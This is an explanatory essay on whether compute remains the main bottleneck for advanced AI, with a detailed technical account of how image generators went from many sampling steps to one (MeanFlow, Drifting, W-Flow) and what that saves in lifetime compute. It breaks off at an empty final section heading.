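# Is compute still the main bottleneck for advanced AI, or have better algorithms removed it?

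## What it means for compute to be the bottleneck

Compute is the calculation that artificial intelligence (AI) requires, and the word also refers to the chips and chip time that supply it. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Today's AI systems are neural networks, which consist of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Setting the weights takes a great deal of arithmetic, and so does using them afterwards. Developers have long treated more compute as the surest way to make a system more capable. If better algorithms can now substitute for more compute, advanced AI may arrive with fewer chips than people expect, and one company's lead may last only until others copy its methods.

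Image generators are a leading example for the view that better algorithms have removed the compute bottleneck. The usual kind, a diffusion model, starts from random noise and cleans it up gradually, running the whole neural network at each step. Adobe Research's *Researchers from Adobe and MIT are making AI image generation 30 times faster* reports that this can take up to a thousand steps. Newer generators can make a picture in one step. Whether this shows that computing power no longer holds AI back depends on what "holding back" means.

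### One answer and a million answers

Training compute is the computation developers perform once to produce a model. For a leading model, this can take tens of thousands of processors running for weeks or months, according to *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, Scientific American's interview with the compute researcher Lennart Heim. Inference compute is the computation a finished model needs each time somebody uses it. In a language model, most of this is one multiplication and one addition per token (a short piece of text) for every weight used. Kimi K2.6, an openly available model, has a trillion weights and uses about 32 billion of them for each token, so each token requires roughly 64 billion FLOP, plus the operations that relate it to the earlier text.

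The time one answer takes is a poor guide to how many answers a fleet of chips can deliver. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, models a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6 for n users at once. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. The time until all of them have their answers, in milliseconds, is about

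max(1.5n, 869 + 0.5n).

The first term is arithmetic, 1.5 milliseconds of it per user. The second is the moving of data: 869 milliseconds to fetch the weights from memory a thousand times, once per output token, however many people are waiting, and another half millisecond for each user's own text. The chips can calculate and fetch at the same time, so the longer job sets the pace. Putting numbers into the formula gives this:

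| Users at once | Time until all have answers | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, whole rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 s | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 s | 1,088 | 109,000 |
| 869 | 1.30 s | 767 | 667,000 |
| 1,738 | 2.61 s | 384 | 667,000 |

Going from one user to 869 makes everyone wait half as long again and multiplies the rack's output by about 580. Beyond that point, doubling the users halves the speed each of them gets and adds nothing to the total. (Real racks are slower. After fitting a fuller version of the model to 111 measured runs, Epoch AI cut its estimate for the rack from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000.)

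So a picture that appears almost instantly may come from a system that could serve millions of people, or from one that has a rack of otherwise idle chips working on a single request. A picture can be made faster by spreading the work over more chips or by reducing the work. Using fewer network evaluations (full runs of the neural network) reduces the work, so it lowers the cost of a picture as well as the wait.

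### The marginal test

The bottleneck is the input for which a given percentage increase would raise output most, with the other inputs held fixed. Using percentages lets us compare inputs with different units, such as chips and researchers. If one percent more compute raised output by 0.8 percent, and one percent more of any other input raised it by less, compute would be the bottleneck. For output Y and inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, the bottleneck is the input with the largest ∂ ln Y / ∂ ln xᵢ.

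This is a stricter standard than being necessary. A language model needs text to train on, but a company that already has more good text than it can process gains little from getting more. An input can also be expensive without being the bottleneck. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026; in all of 2023 it spent $433 million. Spending that much is some evidence that compute is the bottleneck, since companies rarely spend heavily on an input that doesn't help them, but another input might have helped more.

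Suppose an illustration takes 100 minutes: 10 to write the brief, 60 to generate the image, and 30 to check and correct it. If generation becomes 60 times faster, it takes one minute and the total falls to 41. Checking and correcting now takes nearly three quarters of the time, so it is the new bottleneck. Doubling its speed would save 15 minutes, while doubling the speed of generation would save only 30 seconds. The sixtyfold gain in generation has made the whole job about 2.4 times faster, and even instant generation would have made it only 2.5 times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

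A studio that runs the three stages at the same time, each on a different picture, gains even less. It can finish pictures only as fast as its slowest stage allows, so it used to finish one every 60 minutes and now finishes one every 30.

The bottleneck in the supply of compute can also shift. In a classroom model from Stanford, raising the growth of energy supply to 50 percent a year moves the bottleneck to memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can fetch data. The model is a self-described toy, and it treats its inputs as independent even though more chips need more electricity. Live Science's *What's the biggest bottleneck to building better AI?* argues that electricity has replaced compute as the main limit, because money can buy compute. But chips can't run without electricity. If AI companies would gain most from more computing work, and a shortage of electricity stops them from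 getting it, then compute is still the bottleneck and electricity limits its supply. The article's argument gives no reason to think that algorithms have made more compute unimportant.

The minutes in the illustration add up, so speeding up one stage makes that stage matter less. In training, however, better algorithms and more compute are usually thought to multiply. In a post on software progress, Epoch AI defines "effective compute" as the training compute a developer uses times the efficiency gain from better methods. If a new method has a gain of three, the developer can reach last year's capability with a third of the operations, or keep all its chips running and get what would once have taken three times as many. On this formula, one percent more compute raises effective compute by one percent, both before and after the improvement. Epoch AI calls this picture oversimplified, since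 the gain may differ between small models and large ones. Even so, it shows how two people can agree on every number and still disagree about the bottleneck, because one is thinking of a fixed level of capability, which takes less and less compute to reach, and the other is thinking of the best system anybody can build.

### The argument from image generation

Laid out in steps, the optimistic argument runs:

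1. Image generation was slow because each picture needed many network evaluations.
2. Mathematical shortcuts have cut these to one.
3. So the speed of creative output is no longer a limit.
4. What happened in image generation holds for advanced AI in general.

If all of this is right, compute is no longer the main bottleneck.

The first two steps of the argument have good support from people who build the generators. OpenAI's *Consistency Models*, from 2024, attributes slow generation to repeated sampling and offers a one-step method. NVIDIA's *Accelerating Diffusion Models with an Open, Plug-and-Play Offering* calls inefficient sampling a "fundamental bottleneck", though NVIDIA sells the chips and is describing its own software. In *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling*, Geng, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch that makes an image in a single evaluation. One step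 works less well when the image has to follow a written description. In *Extending One-Step Image Generation from Class Labels to Text* (2026), one step scored 0.74 on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, and four steps scored 0.90. SD3.5-Flash, a fast generator that Live Science describes, also uses four steps.

Fredo Durand, an MIT professor who worked on another one-step method, says in MIT's *AI generates high-quality images 30 times faster in a single step* that the method "will dramatically reduce compute costs". His remark is about the cost of generating images and applies only to the second step.

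The third step holds only if generation time was the only serious limit on creative output, and if the speed of generating one picture carries over to everyone's pictures and to other media. The second condition is harder to meet for video, which NVIDIA says takes orders of magnitude more computation than still images. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reports that OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora, in March 2026 to free scarce computing power for other uses.

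The argument depends most on the fourth step, which has the least support. A diffusion model was using its many evaluations to make small corrections to a single picture, and a network could learn to make the whole change at once. Other systems may not contain so much work that they can skip. Language models also produce their output in sequence, one token after another, and engineers can shorten the sequence with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large one checks them all in a single run. Epoch AI estimates that this multiplies a rack's total output by 1.6 to 2. Speculative decoding is one of several techniques, so this figure isn't a limit on what algorithms can do for language models, but it is far below a thousand. Even a large saving in the compute needed to use a model doesn't show how much it takes to train a better one.

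Language models offer more direct support for the conclusion than the analogy does. An Epoch AI study of successive model families credits DeepSeek, a Chinese developer short of hardware, with algorithms that gave it frontier performance without frontier compute. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has described her company's principle as "Do more with less." She told CNBC, in an interview that *Scale vs. Efficiency* relays, that Anthropic had the strongest models for most of the past several years with a fraction of its competitors' compute. But she was praising her own firm, and its later conduct fits the principle rather loosely. By You's figures, Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year, against threefold at OpenAI. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* goes furthest, arguing that once AI systems do AI research themselves,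 they might improve algorithms faster and faster without needing more hardware, though it names compute as the best objection to this view.

### The case that compute still limits AI

The opposing view is that cost and the scale of training still determine what AI systems can do. This view contains two claims, and its defenders often argue for only one of them.

One claim is that models' capabilities would improve much more slowly without more training compute. The Epoch AI post on software progress leans toward this view. It suggests that much of what looks like algorithmic progress may have come from using a few methods at ever larger scale, so progress would slow if training runs stopped growing. The post describes the evidence for this as shaky.

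The other claim is about use. PC Gamer's *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead* quotes a February 2026 post by Logan Kilpatrick, the product lead for Google AI Studio. He guessed that the gap between supply and demand was growing by a single-digit percentage every day. Even one percent a day compounds to nearly fortyfold in a year, so that growth could not last long. But the worry behind his guess was common that spring. Several leading laboratories told Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, that they feared they had spent too little on compute. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026), Vlad Galabov, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, rejects the idea that efficient models will reduce the need for compute, pointing to AI agents, which call a model repeatedly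 to finish one task.

Kilpatrick and Galabov provide good evidence of a shortage of chips for serving customers, but much less evidence about what makes the next model better. A company could be turning customers away for lack of chips while most of the improvement in its models came from better algorithms. It could also have spare capacity for users but be unable to afford the training run it wants.

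### Four questions

"Is compute the bottleneck?" therefore has no single answer until somebody says which output they mean. The evidence can speak to four of them.

Whether compute is a bottleneck for producing one output, such as a picture or a reply, depends on how many operations and how much time the output takes at a given quality. The image generators improved on these measures. For training, it depends on how capable a model a developer can get from a given amount of compute, and how far better methods can substitute for more compute.

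Finding those better methods also takes compute, and more than the usual talk of "training and inference" suggests. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on research and development compute with what the final training runs of their released models cost. The final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3 and 22.6 percent at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and models that were never for sale. The final runs' share of the actual operations is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. But even if a better method had made the final runs free, the companies would still have had to pay for most of their research and development compute.

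The fourth question is how much compute it takes to serve everyone, which depends on the number of users multiplied by how heavily each one uses AI. If ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, Heim told Scientific American, providers need close to a hundred times the compute. If a better algorithm cut the compute per token by a factor of ten, they would still need about ten times as much as before.

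The same chips can often do all four jobs. Epoch AI, working from press reports, puts Anthropic's 2025 compute costs at $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for inference, and Heim says companies constantly trade one use off against the other. If an image generator becomes faster, the chips it no longer needs can go to a training run, an experiment or another customer. How much this helps AI as a whole depends on how short of compute those other uses were.

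## How image generation went from a thousand steps to one

One-step image generators are older than diffusion models. A generative adversarial network (GAN), the leading kind of generator until about 2021, turns random noise into a picture in a single network evaluation. Developers train the generator against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. The two networks are hard to keep in balance, and training often fails. Diffusion models train more reliably and soon made better pictures, but each picture took hundreds or thousands of evaluations. Researchers have since been trying to get back to a single evaluation while keeping training stable.

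### From noise to picture

Many recent generators use a simplified form of diffusion called flow matching. Take a real image x, written as a long list of numbers, and a list of random numbers ε of the same length, and mix them:

z(t) = (1 − t)x + tε

The mixture z is the image x at t = 0 and pure noise ε at t = 1. In between, z moves in a straight line, and its velocity (its rate of change with t) is ε − x.

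To train the network, developers pick an image, some noise and a value of t at random. They feed in the mixture together with t and adjust the weights to shrink the squared difference between the network's output and ε − x. The network gets only the mixture, and many different pairs of image and noise could have produced it. The output with the smallest squared error is therefore the average of ε − x over all those pairs, each weighted by its probability. This average is v(z, t), the velocity at the point z and time t. (Older diffusion models mix image and noise in other proportions, and many of them predict the noise instead of the velocity, but the idea is much the same.)

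A new picture starts as fresh noise, z(1). The generator then follows the equation

dz/dt = v(z, t)

backwards from t = 1 to t = 0. A computer has to do this in steps. Under the simplest rule, Euler's method, it runs the network at the current point, moves against the velocity for a short time h, and repeats:

z(t − h) = z(t) − h · v(z(t), t)

Each step requires one network evaluation, and often two. Many systems use classifier-free guidance, which runs the network once with the requested subject and once without it, then exaggerates the difference to make the picture fit the request better. SiT-XL/2, a flow model with 675 million weights that many papers use for comparison, takes 250 steps, or 500 evaluations with guidance. Xu and Wang (2026), in *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach*, put one evaluation of it at 118.7 billion FLOP, so a picture takes about 59 trillion.

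SiT works on a compressed version of the picture, which researchers call the latent space, rather than on pixels. A separate network, the encoder, shrinks a picture of 256×256 pixels, with three colour values each, to a 32×32 grid with four numbers per cell. This reduces 196,608 numbers to 4,096. A decoder turns the finished grid back into pixels.

### Why large steps miss

Every training mixture travels in a straight line, so it might seem that one big step would do. But the network learns an average over many lines, and the path that follows this average is generally curved. The start of the path shows why. At t = 1 the mixture is pure noise and carries no hint of which image went into it, so the average of ε − x is ε minus the mean of all the training images. One full step from there gives

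ε − (ε − mean image) = mean image.

If the generator takes only one step, it produces the same blurred image whatever noise it starts from. Suppose the training set holds only two "images", the numbers −1 and +1. A single step always lands on their average, 0, which is not in the training set. With many small steps, a point that starts slightly above 0 ends at +1, because +1 becomes the more likely source of the point as the noise decreases, and the velocity turns towards it.

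Measuring how badly this goes for real images takes a score. The usual one is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Researchers generate 50,000 pictures and run them through Inception, an older image-recognition network that turns each picture into 2,048 numbers. They do the same with the real training images, and then compare the mean μ and the covariance Σ of the two collections:

FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½)

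Here Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better, and two collections with the same mean and covariance score zero. The standard test uses ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million labelled photographs. The model generates 256×256-pixel images of specified classes, such as "coral reef". All FID figures below come from this test unless otherwise noted.

Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested JiT-L, an ordinary many-step generator, in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*. Its FID was 2.59 when run in 50 steps, which took 200 evaluations, and 291.59 when run in one step.

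A one-line equation behaves the same way. Let

dz/dt = z, with z(1) = 1.

The exact solution is z(t) = e^(t−1), so z(0) = 1/e, or about 0.368. Euler's method with one step uses the starting velocity of 1 and gives 1 − 1 = 0. With four steps, each step multiplies z by 3/4, which gives (3/4)⁴, or about 0.316.

| Euler steps | Answer | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.118 |
| 4 | 0.316 | 0.051 |
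| 10 | 0.349 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.0002 |

Once the steps are small, making the result ten times more accurate takes ten times as many evaluations. A generator that relies on small steps needs these extra evaluations for every picture it makes.

### Better solvers

The first shortcuts changed how the generator stepped from noise to image, without retraining the network. They have largely been superseded, though many-step generators still use them.

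The diffusion models that became popular in 2020 took about a thousand steps to generate an image and added a little fresh noise at each one. "Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models" (DDIM), from later that year, dropped the fresh noise. The same trained network could then follow a fixed path from the starting noise to the image and skip most of the steps, which made generation 10 to 50 times faster. DDIM also made it possible to treat image generation as solving an ordinary differential equation, and mathematicians had been improving methods for solving such equations for more than a century.

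Heun's method, for instance, takes a provisional Euler step, measures the velocity at the end of it, and then redoes the step with the average of the starting and ending velocities. In the toy case, the starting velocity is 1 and the provisional step ends at 0, where the velocity is also 0, so one Heun step gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Two Heun steps use four evaluations and give 0.391. Four Euler steps also use four evaluations but give 0.316, which is more than twice as far from the exact answer. The classic Runge–Kutta method, again with four evaluations, gives 0.375.

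DPM-Solver, from 2022, exploited something particular to diffusion. Part of the velocity is a known multiple of the current z, and only the rest comes from the network. DPM-Solver works out the known part exactly and approximates the rest, which brought good pictures down to 10 to 20 evaluations. (The toy equation consists entirely of the known kind of part, so a solver of this type gets it right in one step. With images, the part that matters comes from the network.)

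These methods need no new training, but they can't reduce generation to one step. With a single evaluation, any solver has only the velocity at the starting noise, which points to the average image. One-step generation required training the network on a different objective.

### Networks trained for large steps

Step distillation trains a fast generator to reproduce what a slow one does. In progressive distillation, which Xu and Wang trace to 2022, a student network learns to do in one step what its teacher does in two. The student then becomes the teacher for the next round, so ten rounds reduce 1,024 steps to one.

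Training a student model to copy each of its teacher's pictures is hard and perhaps unnecessary. Distribution matching distillation, which Fredo Durand worked on, requires only that the student's pictures as a whole resemble the teacher's, even if individual pictures differ from what the teacher would have made from the same noise. The training needs a helper network that tracks the student's changing output. *Few-Step Generation via Data-Space Iteration* (2026), a recent use of the method, updates the helper four times for each update of the student. The paper starts from a trained SiT-XL/2 and produces a generator that can take up to four steps; further steps didn't improve its FID.

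Xu and Wang, who work at ByteDance, trained a three-step student in two phases. In the first, the student learned to copy a teacher. They saved the teacher's state at three points along its path from noise to picture, and trained the student to get from each state to the next. After 40,000 training steps, the student's FID was 5.23. In the second phase, they dropped the teacher, let the student run all three steps on its own outputs, and trained the whole sequence against a discriminator that compared its pictures with real ones. FID fell to 1.11. When they cut the copying phase to a tenth, FID was 60.58 before the second phase and still fell to 1.69 after it. So copying gave the student a good start, but much of the final quality came from comparison with real images. This method brings back the discriminator, but with a generator that already works before the two are trained against each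 other. The result also depended on the models used. When Xu and Wang used a plain SiT both as the teacher and as the source of the discriminator's features, the second phase brought no improvement, and FID stayed above 8.

Consistency models, OpenAI's one-step method, can be trained without a teacher model. The network f(z, t) takes any point on a path and outputs the point where the path ends. All points on the same path share one end, so training picks two neighbouring points and pushes the network's output at the noisier one towards its output at the cleaner one. At t = 0 the correct output is the image itself, which determines the correct output for the noisier points on the path. In the toy case the correct function is f(z, t) = z·e^(−t), so f(1, 1) ≈ 0.368.

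The network's errors near t = 0 can spread along the chain towards the noise. According to Geng and colleagues, training can be unstable and needs a carefully designed schedule for how finely to divide time. The scale of the problem mattered a lot in their comparison. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 pictures, an improved consistency model had a one-step FID of 2.83, slightly better than their own method's 2.92. On ImageNet, a network of SiT's size trained the same way had a much worse FID of 34.24.

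Shortcut models, which Kevin Frans and colleagues introduced in 2024, take the step size d as an extra input. For the smallest steps the network learns the ordinary velocity. For larger ones it learns from a simple rule: one step of size 2d should end where two steps of size d end. If s is the network's output, this means

s(z, t, 2d) = ½ s(z, t, d) + ½ s(z′, t − d, d), where z′ = z − d · s(z, t, d).

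If the smallest step in the toy case is a quarter, two quarter steps go from 1 to 0.75 to 0.5625, so the generator learns to reach 0.5625 in one half step. Two half steps lead to 0.316, and the generator learns to get there in one full step. The rule therefore cuts four steps to one but leaves their error unchanged. With a smallest step of 1/128, the full step would lead to 0.366, which is close enough to the exact answer for most purposes.

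A shortcut model needs about 16 percent more training compute than the flow model it extends. Training on one example normally takes roughly as much compute as three network evaluations, since correcting the weights takes about twice the work of running the network. A quarter of the examples use the doubling rule, which needs two extra evaluations to produce each target, so the average increase is a quarter of two thirds, or roughly a sixth. On ImageNet the one-step FID was 10.60, a large improvement on 34.24 but still far behind the 2.06 that SiT reaches with 500 evaluations.

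### MeanFlow

Geng and colleagues objected that these methods impose rules on how the network behaves without saying what quantity it ought to learn. Their method, MeanFlow, starts with such a quantity. A speedometer gives a car's velocity at one moment. Dividing the distance covered by the time taken gives its average velocity, and anyone who knows the average can work out where the car ended up without following the road. For a path from time t back to time r, the average velocity is

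u(z(t), r, t) = 1/(t − r) · ∫ᵣᵗ v(z(τ), τ) dτ.

The integral is the whole displacement, z(t) − z(r). Rearranging gives

z(r) = z(t) − (t − r) · u(z(t), r, t),

and for the full interval, with r = 0 and t = 1,

z(0) = z(1) − u(z(1), 0, 1).

A network that gives u correctly needs one evaluation to make a picture, however curved the path is.

The difficulty lies in training it. To compute u from the definition, developers would have to follow the path and add up velocities for every training example, which is the slow process they wanted to avoid. Geng and colleagues get rid of the integral by differentiating. First multiply the definition by t − r:

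(t − r) · u = ∫ᵣᵗ v(z(τ), τ) dτ

Now differentiate both sides with respect to t, keeping r fixed. On the left, the product rule gives u + (t − r) · du/dt. On the right, the derivative of an integral with respect to its upper limit is the integrand at that limit, v(z(t), t). So

u + (t − r) · du/dt = v,

or

**u = v − (t − r) · du/dt.**

This is the MeanFlow identity, which relates the average velocity to the velocity at a single moment without an integral. It is equivalent to the definition of average velocity, so a network that satisfies it everywhere has learned the true average velocity.

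The derivative du/dt needs some care. As t changes, the point z(t) moves too, at the rate v, and both changes affect u. The chain rule gives

du/dt = (∂u/∂z) · v + ∂u/∂t.

For a latent image, ∂u/∂z is a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Standard software can compute the product of this table and v directly, without writing out the table. In the MeanFlow code, computing this product added less than 20 percent to the training time.

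Two replacements turn the identity into something a developer can train with. The true derivatives of u are unknown, so the network's own current derivatives stand in for them. The true v is unknown as well, but ε − x is available for each training example, just as in flow matching. If u_θ is the network's output, the target becomes

u_target = (ε − x) − (t − r) · [(∂u_θ/∂z) · (ε − x) + ∂u_θ/∂t],

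and training reduces the squared difference between u_θ and u_target, treating the target as a fixed number at each update. Using ε − x in place of v is legitimate because the target is linear in it: averaging over all the pairs that could have produced the mixture turns ε − x into v.

The target is somewhat circular because it depends on the network it is meant to correct. But when r = t, the second term vanishes and the target is ε − x, which comes straight from the data. For short intervals the second term is a small correction, and accuracy can spread from there to longer ones. Experiments on a small network support this. Geng and colleagues got their best one-step result, an FID of 61, when r differed from t in only a quarter of the training examples. FID was 67 when r differed from t in every example, and 329 when r always equalled t, which is plain flow matching. They also put deliberate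 mistakes into the derivative. Leaving out the ∂u/∂t part raised FID from 61 to 268, which is good evidence that the improvement comes from the identity itself and not just from some vaguer kind of smoothing.

The toy equation can now be finished. Its average velocity is

u(z, r, t) = z · (1 − e^(−(t−r))) / (t − r),

so at z = 1, r = 0 and t = 1 it is 1 − 1/e = 0.632. One step gives

z(0) = 1 − 0.632 = 0.368,

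which is exact. The identity checks out too: at that point v = 1 and du/dt = 0.368, and 1 − 0.368 = 0.632.

The toy case has a formula for u, but images don't, so a network has to learn u for every possible starting noise. Developers do the work of following the path once, during training, rather than each time they generate an image.

Guidance normally doubles the number of network evaluations, and MeanFlow avoids this too. Geng and colleagues apply guidance to the velocity during training, so the network learns the average velocity of the guided path and makes a picture in one evaluation. For the small network, guidance at the best strength cut FID from 61 to 15.5. Their largest network, about the size of SiT-XL/2, reached 3.43 in one evaluation after training from scratch with no teacher. With longer training and two evaluations, it scored 2.20. DiT-XL/2, an older diffusion model with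 the same kind of network, scores 2.27 with 500 evaluations.

*Improved Mean Flows* (2025) dealt with part of the circularity. It rearranges the identity as v = u + (t − r) · du/dt, computes the whole right-hand side from the network, and trains the result towards ε − x, which doesn't depend on the network. Inside the derivative, it uses the network's estimate of v instead of ε − x, because ε − x varies a lot from one example to the next. These changes lowered the 131-million-weight model's FID from 6.17 to 5.68. Making the guidance strength adjustable and changing how the network receives its conditioning inputs lowered it further, to 4.09. The largest version scored 1.72.

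### One step without compression

By this point the decoder accounted for most of the compute. *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) puts the standard decoder at 310 billion FLOP for a 256×256 picture. That is trivial next to 500 evaluations of SiT, but it is nearly three quarters of the total with MeanFlow, which needs only one evaluation at 119 billion. Amdahl's law applies again here, so going from 500 evaluations to one cuts the total compute per picture by a factor of about 139 rather than 500.

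Pixel MeanFlow gets rid of the decoder by working on pixels from the start. Simply giving MeanFlow pixels to work on fails badly, because the average velocity is made of noise as well as image, and a network struggles to output noise in so many dimensions. Real images are a tiny and orderly subset of all possible arrays of pixels, so they are easier to learn. The network therefore outputs

x(z, r, t) = z − t · u(z, r, t),

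which looks like a clean or slightly blurred picture, and the training code converts it back into u. When r = 0 and t = 1, this output is the finished image.

Whether the network outputs images or velocities hardly matters for small pictures. At 64×64 pixels it scored 3.80 with images and 3.82 with velocities (lower is better). At 256×256, where it handles larger blocks of pixels at once, it scored 9.56 with images and 164.89 with velocities. Working in pixels also lets developers use image-recognition networks to compare the output with the real picture and penalise differences that people would notice. This lowered the score from 9.56 to 3.53, and a larger network trained for longer reached 2.22.

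That network uses 271 billion FLOP per picture and needs no decoder. A pixel-based diffusion model from 2023 used 1,000 steps with guidance, which took 2,000 evaluations at 555 billion FLOP each, and reached an FID of 2.44. Pixel MeanFlow uses about 4,100 times less computing and gets a slightly better result. This comparison overstates the gain, though, because diffusion models had long stopped needing a thousand steps. A fairer comparison is with PixelDiT, a recent pixel-based model that uses 200 evaluations. Pixel MeanFlow needs about 230 times less computing than PixelDiT, but PixelDiT has the better FID, at 1.61.

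### Moving the path into training

MeanFlow still depends on diffusion's path from noise to image, even though the finished generator skips to the end of it. Two methods from 2026 don't use that path. Their networks turn noise into an image in one evaluation from the start of training, and training gradually makes those images more like real ones.

Drifting Models came first, in February. At each training step the network makes a batch of pictures, and the training code works out a direction in which each one should move. *Drifting Field Policy* (2026), which carries the method over from pictures to choosing actions, gives the direction as

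V(x) = V⁺(x) − V⁻(x).

The first term pulls a generated picture towards nearby real ones. The second pushes it away from other generated pictures, so they don't all end up in the same place. Training adjusts the network to output the moved pictures. If the generated pictures have the same distribution as the real ones, the two terms cancel and the pictures stay where they are. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) reports scores of 1.54 in latent space and 1.61 on pixels. The pixel version uses 87 billion FLOP per picture, while StyleGAN-XL, one of the best GANs, uses 1,574 billion and scores 2.30.

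Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows*, point out a gap in this reasoning. Pull and push cancel when the two distributions match, but they may also cancel when the distributions don't match, and then training stalls. Their method, W-Flow, starts from a measure of the mismatch between generated and real pictures, the Sinkhorn divergence. It then moves every generated picture in the direction that reduces the mismatch fastest. The measure comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one pile of material into the shape of another with the least effort. The direction for a picture x is

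V(x) = T_real(x) − T_gen(x).

The training code computes T_real(x) by assigning the whole batch of generated pictures to the whole batch of real ones at low total cost, then taking the weighted average of the real pictures assigned to x. It computes T_gen(x) from a similar assignment between two batches of generated pictures. Every real picture in the batch must receive its share of the assignment, so rare kinds of picture can't drop out just because the generator doesn't make anything like them yet.

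With this measure, V is zero everywhere only if the two distributions are equal, so training has no equilibrium at a wrong distribution. This doesn't prove that training will always reach the right one, which mathematicians have shown only for Gaussian distributions.

The experiments support the change. In a test with a small network and 100 passes through the data, Drifting scored 8.46 and W-Flow 7.29, where lower is better. A better form of guidance brought W-Flow to 7.08. The second batch of generated pictures was essential. When Han and colleagues used a single batch, each picture matched mostly with itself, and the score worsened to 17.57. They also trained both methods on a set of faces that was 95 percent older people and 5 percent children. Drifting generated almost no children's faces, while W-Flow still generated them. The full-size W-Flow reached an FID of 1.29 in May 2026.

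Both methods usually use a pretrained image network to measure distances between pictures, while MeanFlow does not. They also train for a long time. The best W-Flow results with the small and medium networks took 1,280 passes through the data, compared with 240 for most MeanFlow models.

### The records

| Generator | Date | Network evaluations | Separate decoder | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | 2022 | 1 | no | 2.30 |
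| DiT-XL/2 | 2022 | 500 | yes | 2.27 |
| SiT-XL/2 | 2024 | 500 | yes | 2.06 |
| GenFirst | August 2026 | 500 | yes | 0.97 |
| Improved consistency training | 2023 | 1 | yes | 34.24 |
| Shortcut model | 2024 | 1 | yes | 10.60 |
| MeanFlow | May 2025 | 1 | yes | 3.43 |
| Improved MeanFlow | December 2025 | 1 | yes | 1.72 |
| Pixel MeanFlow | early 2026 | 1 | no | 2.22 |
| Drifting Model | February 2026 | 1 | yes | 1.54 |
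| W-Flow | May 2026 | 1 | yes | 1.29 |
| CrossFlow | June 2026 | 1 | no | 1.62 |

The one-step score fell from 34 to 1.29 in under three years, mostly with networks of similar size. W-Flow's network has 679 million weights, about as many as SiT's, and scores better with one evaluation than SiT does with 500. But the slow methods have also improved, and the best of them still leads with 0.97. *CrossFlow* (2026) scores 1.62 with only 461 million weights and no separate decoder.

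In Xu and Wang's September 2026 comparison, W-Flow still has the best one-step score among methods that don't train on the FID statistic or related statistics. Their own generator improves with more steps, scoring 1.47 in one, 1.15 in two and 1.11 in three, but a fourth step brings no gain.

The lowest one-step score, 0.72, should be considered separately from the others because it came from training on FID itself. Yang and colleagues got it in April 2026 by training a finished generator further. People had thought training on FID was impractical, because a reliable FID needs tens of thousands of pictures and a training step can handle perhaps a thousand. Yang and colleagues keep running averages of the mean and covariance over recent pictures, and compute corrections to the weights from only the latest 1,024. The method also works on generators that weren't trained to produce pictures in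 one step. It lowered JiT-L's one-step score from 291.59 to 0.77.

A score is weaker evidence of quality when the model was trained to improve it, a problem that *AdvFD* (2026) calls "Fréchet hacking". Real photographs held out of ImageNet's training set score 1.68 on FID, where lower is better, so a generator that scores 0.72 beats them, even though people can still tell its pictures from real ones.

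## What one-step image generation still costs

Speed hardly limits a person waiting for one picture from a finished generator any more. The optimistic argument is that speed no longer limits creative output in general, but this would also have to be true for free-text prompts, video and the demand of millions of users. The argument also leaves out the compute needed to develop the generator.

### The lifetime account

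Over its whole life, a generator uses

total compute = training + images × evaluations per image × FLOP per evaluation.

Cutting the number of evaluations shrinks only the second part. Suppose half of the total goes on making pictures, at 50 evaluations each. With one evaluation each, the total falls to 0.5 + 0.5/50 = 0.51 of what it was, so the whole account shrinks by a factor of 1.96 and not 50. More generally, if making pictures takes a share s of the total and the evaluations fall by a factor k, the total falls by a factor of

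1 / (1 − s + s/k).

With k = 50, a share of 90 percent gives a factor of 8.5, and a share of 99 percent gives 34.

The share depends on how many pictures people make. MeanFlow, the method that learns the average velocity, usually trains for 240 passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, or about 307 million examples. Each example takes roughly as much compute as three evaluations, so training takes about 920 million evaluations, leaving aside the extra work for guidance and for the derivative. Suppose a slow generator of the same size needs the same training and then 500 evaluations per picture. Leaving out the decoder, the totals are:

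| Pictures made | Total evaluations, slow generator | Total evaluations, one-step generator | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.97 billion | 0.92 billion | 1.05 times |
| 1.84 million | 1.84 billion | 0.92 billion | 2 times |
| 100 million | 51 billion | 1.02 billion | 50 times |
| 1 billion | 501 billion | 1.92 billion | 261 times |

Generating each picture with a single evaluation of the network saves a popular service nearly all the compute it previously used to make pictures, but it saves almost nothing for a laboratory that trains a generator, tests it on 50,000 pictures and moves on.

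### What the training takes

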